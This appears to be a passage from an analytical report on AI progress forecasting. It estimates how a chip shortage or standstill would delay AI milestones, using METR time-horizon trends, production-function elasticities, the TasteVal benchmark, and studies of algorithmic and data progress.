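The 2029 date assumes a seven-month doubling time, which is already outdated. In January, METR (2026) revised its benchmark and found a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023, compared with 196 days over the full period. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If that pace continued, AI would complete one-month tasks (about 167 hours of work) half the time by the autumn of 2027, before the slowdown that was expected to delay this milestone until 2033.

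Measurement error probably does not explain the acceleration. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The time horizons could be off by a factor of more than two, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check did not test for the bias that would arise if METR recruited stronger people to time the harder tasks.

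*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take humans two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This also weakens the case for a neat power law, because some of the smooth early growth in time horizons happened in a range where longer tasks were barely harder. But the leading models had reached about an hour by March 2025, so growth since then has been in a range where longer tasks really are harder.

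The acceleration fits poorly with the proportional rule. The time horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, which nearly doubles its growth rate, so the growth rate of compute should have nearly doubled too. For a lab whose compute had been growing fourfold a year, that would mean growth of about 15-fold a year. This doesn't seem to have happened. According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), the growth of research labour has accelerated but the growth of compute has not.

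In the Jones equation, faster progress without faster compute growth would appear as a rise in k, the yield of each experiment. A new training method could raise k. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began to improve faster around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, although this may apply mainly to fields such as programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A single jump in k would speed up software progress only for a while, since ideas would get harder to find again and growth would drift back towards (λ/β) × gX. The faster pace would last only if k kept rising, which could happen if AI systems did more of the research each year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration.

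Davidson concludes that extra labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress without compute holding it back. This rules out the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck, including a model with experiment compute as its only input. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. The speed-up also happened while labs were adding chips very quickly, so they had plenty of compute to test whatever the extra labour produced, which they would not have in a standstill.

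## How much a cut in experiment compute slows research

Research takes people as well as chips, so if a lab loses half its experiment compute, its research probably slows by less than half. Most estimates imply that a fivefold cut would make research about half as fast. In the running example, counting researchers as a second input reduces the delay from almost two years to about 1.7 years. The delay falls so little because labs' compute has grown much faster than their staff, so compute accounts for most of the growth in research effort.

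### Researchers as a second input

The simplest formula with two inputs is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists have long used to describe how capital and labour produce output. For AI research it reads

R = X^a × L^b

R is research effort, which takes the place of experiment compute in the Jones equation. X is experiment compute and L is research labour. The exponents a and b are elasticities, which the formula assumes are constant. If a is 0.4, 1% more experiment compute always adds about 0.4% to research effort, whether a lab has a thousand chips or a million. A tenfold cut in experiment compute therefore divides research effort by the same factor that a tenfold increase would multiply it by.

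A lab left with a fifth of its chips would drop the least promising experiments, combine others and stop failing runs earlier, so it would still produce more than a fifth as many results. This means the elasticity of research output with respect to experiment compute is below 1.

The lowest estimate in common use gives compute an exponent of about 0.33 and labour about 0.67. Whitfill and colleagues use these exponents in an appendix that adds staff to their model, taking them from an earlier analysis of OpenAI by Ho and Whitfill. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, they calculate that halving compute growth would cut the growth of METR's time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% if compute were the only input. The two results are close because compute contributes through training runs as well as experiments.

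The AI Futures Model uses a slightly higher figure, based on interviews and surveys. Its forecasters assume that ten times as much experiment compute would give about 2.5 times the research effort, which implies an elasticity of 0.40. A LessWrong commenter writing about export controls derives an elasticity of 0.43 from survey answers collected for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, and also tries 0.5. The commenter therefore expects algorithmic progress to go about half as fast if labs have a fifth of the compute and the same researchers.

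The table converts these elasticities into immediate slowdowns, assuming that the speed of discovery is proportional to research effort (λ = 1).

| Basis of the estimate | Elasticity | Fivefold cut | Tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI analysis used by Whitfill and colleagues | 0.33 | 1.7 times slower | 2.1 times slower |
| AI Futures Model | 0.40 | 1.9 times slower | 2.5 times slower |
| *AI 2027* survey answers | 0.43 | 2.0 times slower | 2.7 times slower |
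| Rounder guess in the export-control comment | 0.50 | 2.2 times slower | 3.2 times slower |
| Compute as the only input | 1.00 | 5 times slower | 10 times slower |

The first four rows are close together, but they aren't independent measurements, because three of them depend on what researchers or forecasters expect. Nobody has tested any of them by taking away a large share of a leading lab's chips. Some guesses are lower. For example, one reader of a related analysis supposed that doubling Anthropic's chips would raise its output by only 18%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.24.

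These figures are for a level drop. A standstill doesn't slow research at first, because the lab keeps all its chips. Research falls behind later, as the lab goes without the new chips it would have bought. In the running example, after one year experiment compute is a quarter of what it would have been, and after two years it is a sixteenth. At an elasticity of 0.4, research effort is then lower than it would have been by a factor of 1.7 after one year and 3 after two.

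### From an elasticity to a delay

To work out the delay, a forecaster also needs to know how fast the two inputs normally grow. An input with a modest elasticity can still drive most of the progress if it grows quickly. The compute share of software growth (φ) combines the two:

φ = a × gX / (a × gX + b × gL)

Here gX and gL are the growth rates of experiment compute and research labour, in doublings per year. If φ is 0, software progress doesn't depend on compute growth, and if φ is 1, it depends only on compute growth.

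A calculation with the AI Futures Model's parameters gives a φ of about 0.7. Experiment compute initially grows about threefold a year and human labour about twofold, and the calculation assumes that these rates slow to about twofold and 1.5-fold by 2030. Ten times the compute gives 2.5 times the research effort. The model's forecasters estimate that a hundred times as many coders working in parallel would only double research effort, and the calculation raises this to threefold to allow for other kinds of research work. Research effort then grows by roughly 40% a year from added compute and roughly 15% from added labour, so compute supplies about 70% of the growth.

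Whitfill and colleagues use exponents that weight labour twice as heavily as compute, but the result is similar. If compute grows fourfold a year and staff 1.6-fold, φ is about 0.6.

A simple formula for the delay follows from φ. It doesn't come from any of the published models, but it needs only the Jones equation and the Cobb-Douglas function. Suppose a shock leaves training and experiment compute τ years behind their old paths, while research labour grows as before. Training compute is then τ × gC doublings behind. Software would normally have gained τ × gA doublings in that time, and a share φ of that gain would have come from compute growth. In the long run, software therefore ends up τ × φ × gA doublings behind. Adding the two gaps and dividing by the normal growth of effective compute gives

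delay = τ × (gC + φ × gA) / (gC + gA)

When φ is 0, the formula reduces to the one for algorithms that improve on a fixed schedule, and when φ is 1, it gives the compute-only result, in which the AI delay equals the hardware delay. In the running example, a φ of 0.7 gives an AI delay of 2 × (2 + 1.4) / 4 = 1.7 years.

| Software progress per year | φ = 0 | φ = 0.4 | φ = 0.6 | φ = 0.7 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
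| 2-fold | 1.33 years | 1.60 years | 1.73 years | 1.80 years | 2.00 years |
| 4-fold | 1.00 years | 1.40 years | 1.60 years | 1.70 years | 2.00 years |
| 10-fold | 0.75 years | 1.25 years | 1.50 years | 1.63 years | 2.00 years |

At a φ of 0.6 or 0.7, the rate of software progress has little effect on the delay. Varying the rate from twofold to tenfold a year changes the delay by about two or three months, compared with seven months if algorithms improve on a fixed schedule.

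The formula holds once compute growth has returned to normal and software progress to its steady rate. Nearer milestones are delayed less, because the slowdown in research takes time to build up. With an elasticity of 0.4 and a φ of 0.7, a milestone one year away when the shock began arrives about 1.4 years late, compared with about 1.6 years for one three years away and about 1.7 years for one five years away.

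The same formula applies to a drop in the level of compute if τ is the time compute takes to grow back to its old level. After a fivefold cut, compute growing fourfold a year takes about 14 months to recover (τ = 1.16 years), so distant milestones arrive about a year late.

If compute never starts growing again, there is no fixed delay. In the running example, growth in effective compute would gradually slow from four doublings a year to 0.6, the part that comes from growth in research labour. The timing of the stop also matters. In the AI Futures Model, with one forecaster's settings, stopping all growth in training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delays the Automated Coder milestone from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 delays the milestone only to March 2031, because by then it is close and the missing chips have little effect before it is reached.

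All of this assumes that hiring continues during the shock. As Whitfill and colleagues point out, the same investment pays for both staff and compute, and if growth in both slows together, the compute-only result applies again. In a chip shortage caused by a war, hiring could slow because investors might withdraw, or labs with money they can't spend on chips might compete harder for researchers.

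### When thinking cannot replace chips

A fixed elasticity becomes hard to believe when the cut is very large. If a lab loses 99% of its chips, its researchers will spend most of their time waiting for results, and one more chip should then be worth much more than the Cobb-Douglas function suggests. Economists allow for this with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

R = [α × X^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

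The parameter ρ describes how well one input replaces the other, and α sets the weight on compute. When ρ is 0, the formula reduces to the Cobb-Douglas function. When ρ is above 0, compute and labour are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with enough of the other. When ρ is below 0, they are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays constant raises research effort only up to a ceiling. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution instead, which is σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), so a σ below 1 means the inputs are complements.

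The next table starts from a lab where both inputs matter equally (α = 0.5) and changes only the compute.

| ρ | 5 times more compute | 5 times less | 10 times more | 10 times less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 times faster | 2.2 times slower | 3.2 times faster | 3.2 times slower |
| −0.2 | 2.1 times faster | 2.4 times slower | 2.8 times faster | 3.6 times slower |
| −0.4 | 2.0 times faster | 2.5 times slower | 2.4 times faster | 4.1 times slower |
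| −1 | 1.7 times faster | 3.0 times slower | 1.8 times faster | 5.5 times slower |

When compute and researchers are complements, a cut in compute slows research more than an equal increase speeds it up. Extra chips are of limited use because the lab soon runs out of people with good ideas for using them. Taking chips away makes the scarce input, compute, even scarcer, and researchers can do little to make up for the loss.

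The choice of production function affects how well a survey about having more compute can be used to estimate the effect of a cut. The AI Futures Model's 2.5-fold figure came from asking how much ten times more compute would speed up research. Under Cobb-Douglas, a tenfold cut would therefore make research 2.5 times slower. Under a CES function with ρ = −0.4, the same answer implies that the cut would make research about 4.2 times slower. The model uses a CES function for this part of research, so its elasticity of 0.4 is only a local approximation.

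There is little direct survey evidence on how having less compute would affect research. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked experts in 2019 about unlimited compute instead, and most expected it to speed up progress by at least 50%. That shows researchers wanted more chips, but it gives almost no information on how they would cope with fewer.

The value of ρ matters less for the standstill in the running example than for a level drop. In a standstill, labs keep their existing chips and miss out only on additional ones, which would have brought shrinking returns. The long-run delay also stays between one and two years whatever ρ is, as long as compute growth returns to normal. In the table, a tenfold level drop immediately slows research by a factor of about three to more than five, depending on ρ.

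### What labs' spending suggests

The most direct attempt to measure how easily compute and staff can replace each other in AI research gave two opposite results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each lab chose the cheapest mix that would produce a given amount of research. If so, how a lab's mix changes with prices shows how easily one input replaces the other.

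Over that period, the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and labs responded by using far more compute per employee. In the first version of the model, where research depends on raw compute and labour, this response gives a σ of 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes.

In the other version, research depends on how many experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. That number is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. As models grew, the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, but labs kept paying for them. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

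Both values are hard to accept. With a σ of 2.58 and equal weights, a lab with no chips would still progress at about a third of its normal speed, which is hard to believe in a field where researchers learn mostly by running experiments. A σ of zero implies that a fivefold cut in experiments makes research five times slower, even if the lab chooses the remaining experiments better.

Whitfill and Wu offer one reason to doubt the first version. Adding training compute to the regression completely changes the estimate, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right input. The other version has a weakness in its data, though. Labs don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant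 by assumption. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which helps explain the close fit (R² = 0.98) and leaves little for prices to explain. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, which makes the one-third figure look doubtful even for 2024.

The rest of the evidence is thin too. The regressions use only 27 observations, one per lab per year, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings and salary websites. A reader also questioned the assumption that labs choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff. By the reader's guesses, Anthropic's ratio of compute spending to staff spending was about nine times too high for the returns it was getting. If labs buy chips for other reasons, such as impressing investors or securing supply before rivals, their spending is weak evidence of how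 well staff and compute can substitute for each other.

Even if the near-frontier version is right, a standstill may slow research less than that version's σ implies. Research compute and training compute would both stop growing, so their ratio would stay the same and the lab could run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Taken literally, this model predicts that a standstill wouldn't slow software progress, and the delay in the running example would be one year. Research would slow only if the lab took chips from experiments to keep enlarging its training runs.

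### Borrowing numbers from factories

Without good data on AI labs, some economists use estimates from other industries. Epoch AI argued that compute would hold back a software-only acceleration, citing Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that σ is about 0.7 in US manufacturing (a ρ of −0.4). Tom Davidson replied to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With equal weights, a ρ of −0.4 means that even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could make AI software improve only six times faster on today's chips. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, and over most of that range the limit is between about two and 100 times today's speed.

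Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts any below 30. Abundant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the software, whereas a washing machine factory has few comparable options. Davidson therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. The argument depends on intuitions about a situation nobody has seen, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

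Several of Davidson's other arguments are about a sudden abundance of cognitive labour, and they are weaker when applied to a shortage of chips. Economic estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson expects very fast AI researchers to reorganise in days or weeks. Human researchers would take longer, so the lower, short-run estimates may be a better guide to the first year or two of a chip shock. Davidson also notes that the factory studies measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher to the level of the best employee would make progress six times faster. A chip shortage wouldn't make researchers smarter, though it might give labs a stronger reason to let their best people choose the experiments.

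One argument is that a lab with a constant stock of chips can still run more experiments as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the lab's software progress fades more slowly than its raw compute suggests. A critic might say that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase their number if the largest models still use just as many chips. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so labs have been able to run fewer near-frontier experiments over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. Whether small experiments are good enough depends on how well their results carry over to larger models.

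In the online discussion of the note, one reader raised a more basic objection to low values of ρ. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and the labour devoted to frontier research by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become a severe bottleneck long ago, and extra chips should add almost nothing. Yet labs still want more of both. Davidson found this a convincing objection to the simple version of the CES function and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2. The objection is weaker if the compute input is measured by the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed much less.

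The AI Futures Project points out another gap in these models. A lab with enough labour could switch to research that needs less compute, but the project's own model doesn't allow for this switch. The omission matters most once AI supplies the labour. In a two-year shortage with human researchers, it probably makes the estimated slowdown somewhat too large.

### What researchers expect

Interviews with people who run these experiments give some idea of where the limits are. In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked each of five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. In this scenario, research labour would rise 900-fold while compute kept growing at its usual rate.

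Most of the five thought the time needed to run experiments would become the main constraint. One said compute was already holding research back, because there was a backlog of experiments. Overall, they guessed that progress would be two to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were.

A 900-fold increase in labour that speeds up research only two to 20 times implies a labour elasticity between 0.10 and 0.44. If doubling both inputs doubled research effort, the compute elasticity would be between 0.56 and 0.90, higher than any of the estimates from labs or surveys. But a fixed elasticity is unlikely to hold over such a large increase in labour. In the CES function with equal weights, the interviewees' guesses fit any ρ from −1 to just below zero, which is nearly the whole range over which Davidson and the sceptics disagree. The interviews therefore suggest that a compute-only model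 is too strict and that perfect substitution is wrong, but they don't much narrow the range of possibilities in between.

The researchers said more about how a lab might save compute. One thought that avoiding subtle mistakes, such as running a well-coded experiment that answers the wrong question, would bring a large gain. Another suggested that a few experiments account for most of the value, so better selection could help a lot. Others doubted this, saying that good researchers already choose experiments well, that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do, and that labs already manage their chips carefully, at least for large experiments. Forethought also warns that the five researchers, who were found through professional networks, don't represent the field and probably expect faster progress than most researchers.

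### Getting more from the same chips

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tests how much compute good judgement can save. It uses eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model. To separate the quality of research decisions from the quality of programming, a human or an AI system chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent always carried them out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100.

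Twenty-four human experts took part, at least two for each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They then measured how much compute an AI system needed to reach the same score. The humans and AI systems used the same chips and the same coder, so differences in their results came from their choice of experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much from its compute as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). The human baseline matched the final score of an older model, OpenAI's o1, with only about 7% of o1's compute.

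This is good evidence against any model in which thinking can't replace compute. If a lab's researchers chose experiments as well as the human baseline and then became 2.3 times better at it, the gain would offset a 2.3-fold cut in experiment compute, which is about seven months of missing growth in the running example. At an elasticity of 0.4, the same gain would raise research effort by about 40%.

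The result may not carry over fully to a leading lab. Each attempt ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of two means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn note that this differs from needing half the hardware, because a longer run lets a researcher learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, while a larger cluster runs more experiments at once. The tasks were also far smaller than frontier research and had quick, reliable scores. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

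The savings came mostly from applying known techniques well. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 final submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. The people who made the best human attempts were also better than at least one leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, at judging whether a result was real. They measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas the model rarely repeated an experiment. During a shortage, labs would have fewer chips for repeat runs, and a researcher who mistakes noise for progress wastes the experiments that follow.

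More reasoning between experiments may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval includes no gain. It began to predict results and to set rules for stopping failing experiments. But total costs rose by 53%, and the extra reasoning also runs on AI chips, so a lab with a constant stock of chips would have to take some from other work.

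The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued through a standstill, better judgement would double the value of each experiment four times a year, twice as many doublings as the running example takes away. The quality of the final results has doubled only about every 15 months, because a model that quickly matches the best human score doesn't necessarily go far beyond it. The three-month trend also occurred while labs were adding chips.

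## Whether new algorithms need large computers to be found and to pay off

Researchers can usually find a new algorithm with a small fraction of a leading lab's chips, but some algorithms save much compute only in very large training runs. The equations so far leave out this difference because they represent software progress as one smooth quantity. The difference matters in a standstill because part of measured software progress comes from using the same algorithms in ever larger runs. That part stops when training runs stop growing, even if research continues. If it makes up half of measured software progress, the delay in the running example rises from 1 year to 1.5 years when the other half follows a fixed schedule, and from 1.7 to about 1.85 years when the other half depends on research.

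### What a discovery costs

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The list covers methods used in two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett estimated the total operations needed to train every model in the original paper. Barnett also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips at once but only briefly.

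Many of these discoveries took little computation. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips, which a single H100 could now do in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation, typically because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model.

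Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. Capping compute at either the amount used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or eight H100 GPUs would have ruled out only about half of them. Because the innovations' compute requirements span several orders of magnitude, doubling a cap changes the share it rules out only a little. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

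The computing requirements for developing new algorithms are rising, however. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If current trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s running for roughly a month. That is still a small amount for a leading lab. The chips OpenAI was using for research at the end of 2025 were equal to roughly 870,000 H100s, enough to run more than 800 such projects at once.

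During a standstill, a leading lab would therefore still have enough computing power for almost any single discovery of this kind, but it would be limited in how many ideas it could test. If the computing power used per project kept rising 2.5-fold a year, two years without new chips would cut the number of projects a lab could run to about a sixth. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because some of the rise seems to come from researchers using more chips simply because they had them.

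The main weakness of Barnett's estimates is that they count only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method. They leave out failed ideas, earlier work, most later tests at larger scale, and anything closed labs keep secret. If only one idea in a hundred works, those 800 projects produce eight discoveries, and losing chips starts to matter. But researchers under a cap would choose their experiments more carefully, so the calculation could also overstate the effect of a shortage.

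The lack of large-scale tests may matter most. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. Epoch AI also suggests that training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Both are post-training methods, which Barnett's list excludes.

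*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Its main example is the Transformer, which needed scale to show its full benefit. But the Transformer's inventors found it with little compute (eight chips, by Barnett's count). A better example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Its first tests, in 2019, mostly used small models that had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew.

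Josephson accepts that labs don't need constant frontier-sized runs to find such methods, and suggests that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are probably large enough. A leading lab would still have plenty of chips for those experiments during a standstill.

### Savings that grow with the training run

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the best evidence on when algorithms pay off. It reports two sets of experiments. The first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model represents word order, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach a fixed prediction error. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so all the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold improvement rather than the 21.7-fold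 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

In the second set, they trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to each design:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

L is the prediction error, 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can avoid, a is a constant, and α describes how quickly extra training compute reduces the rest. They found an α of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal shows how the Transformer's advantage grows:

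compute saving ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute multiplies its efficiency advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. Epoch AI reports that, in the paper's first version, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. In the revised version, these figures are 7.9 and 29.

A second change, a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, also became more valuable with scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that favoured increasing model size over training data as compute budgets grew. In 2022 the team behind a model called Chinchilla found that developers should increase both in equal proportion. The two rules work about equally well in small training runs, but the Chinchilla rule is clearly better in large ones.

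*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates these results to a typical notable model of 2023, trained with about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, the total saving compared with an LSTM is 3,360-fold. The switch to the early Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7 and everything else 2.6. Counted in doublings, the first two changes account for 88% of the gain.

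Josephson's team tested the smaller changes separately on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. They called an advance compute-independent if it helped even small models, and compute-dependent if it helped only with a lot of compute. Three compute-independent changes together cut training compute by a factor of 3.5, while multi-query attention saved none. For the Transformer, Josephson cites gains of 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Because the team tested only one model size, its classification relies partly on other people's papers. Both the team's work and the MIT experiments indicate that small, general improvements exist but don't add up to much.

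### Compute growth counted twice

If an algorithm's benefit grows with scale, measured efficiency can rise without any new discovery. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A lab discovers a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at its current scale. It then builds much larger models, for which the same method makes training four times as efficient. An analyst comparing the new models with the old ones would record a fourfold algorithmic gain, although most of it came from the extra compute. The formula E = C × A would then count the growth in compute twice, in both C and A.

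The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of modern Transformers that differ only in training compute. Their algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer of the same size.

A standstill in compute would eliminate less algorithmic progress than the 88% figure suggests, because the Transformer beats the LSTM even in small runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of the MIT paper to compare progress with and without growth in compute. With the actual growth in compute, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, they would have become only 155 times as efficient. The smaller gain amounts to about half as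 many doublings, nearly all of which come from the switch to the Transformer.

The delay formula can include this effect. Let s be the share of measured software progress that comes from larger training runs. During a shock, that share falls behind along with training compute. The remaining share, 1 − s, depends on research as before, so

delay = τ × (gC + [s + (1 − s) × φ] × gA) / (gC + gA)

This extension is a simple approximation and doesn't come from a published model. In the running example, it gives these delays for distant milestones.

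| Share of software progress from larger training runs (s) | Rest follows a fixed schedule (φ = 0) | Rest depends on research (φ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 years | 1.70 years |
| 25% | 1.25 years | 1.78 years |
| 50% | 1.50 years | 1.85 years |
| 75% | 1.75 years | 1.93 years |

The correction matters most for models in which software progress is exogenous. Even if researchers find new algorithms on schedule, a lab that can't enlarge its training runs doesn't get the full benefit of them. In models where progress depends heavily on experiments, the chip shock already slows most of it, so the correction adds only a month or two to the delay.

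Davidson thinks larger training runs account for a small share of the efficiency doublings in the figures that AI companies probably use. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, the new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company could test the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, where they might be 2.5 times as efficient. In this example, larger training runs account for about a quarter of the doublings. The bias is smaller than in the historical comparison because training compute grows for only one year instead of eight.

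The correction a forecaster needs therefore depends on how gA was estimated. An estimate based on a decade of published models probably needs a larger correction than one based on a lab's comparison with its own previous algorithms. Davidson wants AI companies to publish these internal comparisons, which would resolve much of the uncertainty.

Research done during the standstill could also bring gains later. Forethought points out that a method that triples efficiency today might give a hundredfold gain in much larger future runs. Larger runs also make such methods easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM. During a standstill, labs would have to look for new methods at a scale they had already explored, so they might not notice some of the best ones until the chip supply recovered.

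### A long way from the test runs

The evidence for scale-dependent gains comes from tiny models. The largest Transformer in the MIT scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight older chips. In the first version, as Epoch AI notes, the researchers extrapolated over at least five orders of magnitude, using runs of at most 10^18 FLOP (under 10^17 for the LSTMs) to estimate gains at 10^23.

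Small errors in the slopes become large over that distance. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain of 3,360-fold ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case. A better-tuned LSTM might also scale better than theirs did. Developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the researchers found very little work on scaling LSTMs.

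Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than the paper estimates. The paper assumes that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, reduce the compute needed by a factor of two at every scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the saving grows with scale, though their estimates of its size differ widely: one is sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and the other is 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP.

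Much less is known about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It probably needs a fairly capable model to start from, since a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Today's leading models are already capable enough, and a standstill wouldn't change that. It is unclear whether the gains keep growing with scale, and no study has measured them as cleanly as the gains from the Transformer.

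### Better data as the other explanation

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software progress were tenfold a year, its training should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but Epoch AI observes that the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most of the gains to better training data. Developers used to train on loosely filtered web pages, but they now select and rewrite much of their data and generate some of it with other models.

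For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public model recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a new recipe didn't need a particular dataset to work.

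If most software progress comes from data, more of it should continue when training runs stop growing. Labs could keep improving their data for models of the same size, although filtering and generating it would still take chips. But Patel and Han's models were small too, and small models may benefit unusually from careful filtering. A large model can learn from much messier text, and heavy filtering can leave too little text to train it. Patel and Han also suggest that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Their benchmark comparison, made at a fixed, small scale, doesn't measure this benefit.

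Most of the datasets were also selected from the same web scrape. Selection can't keep improving forever, and Patel and Han didn't test whether synthetic text can replace new sources.

### What Anthropic's figures add

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides evidence from much larger models. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that this figure includes post-training. A commenter there notes that the company's largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only most of the models.

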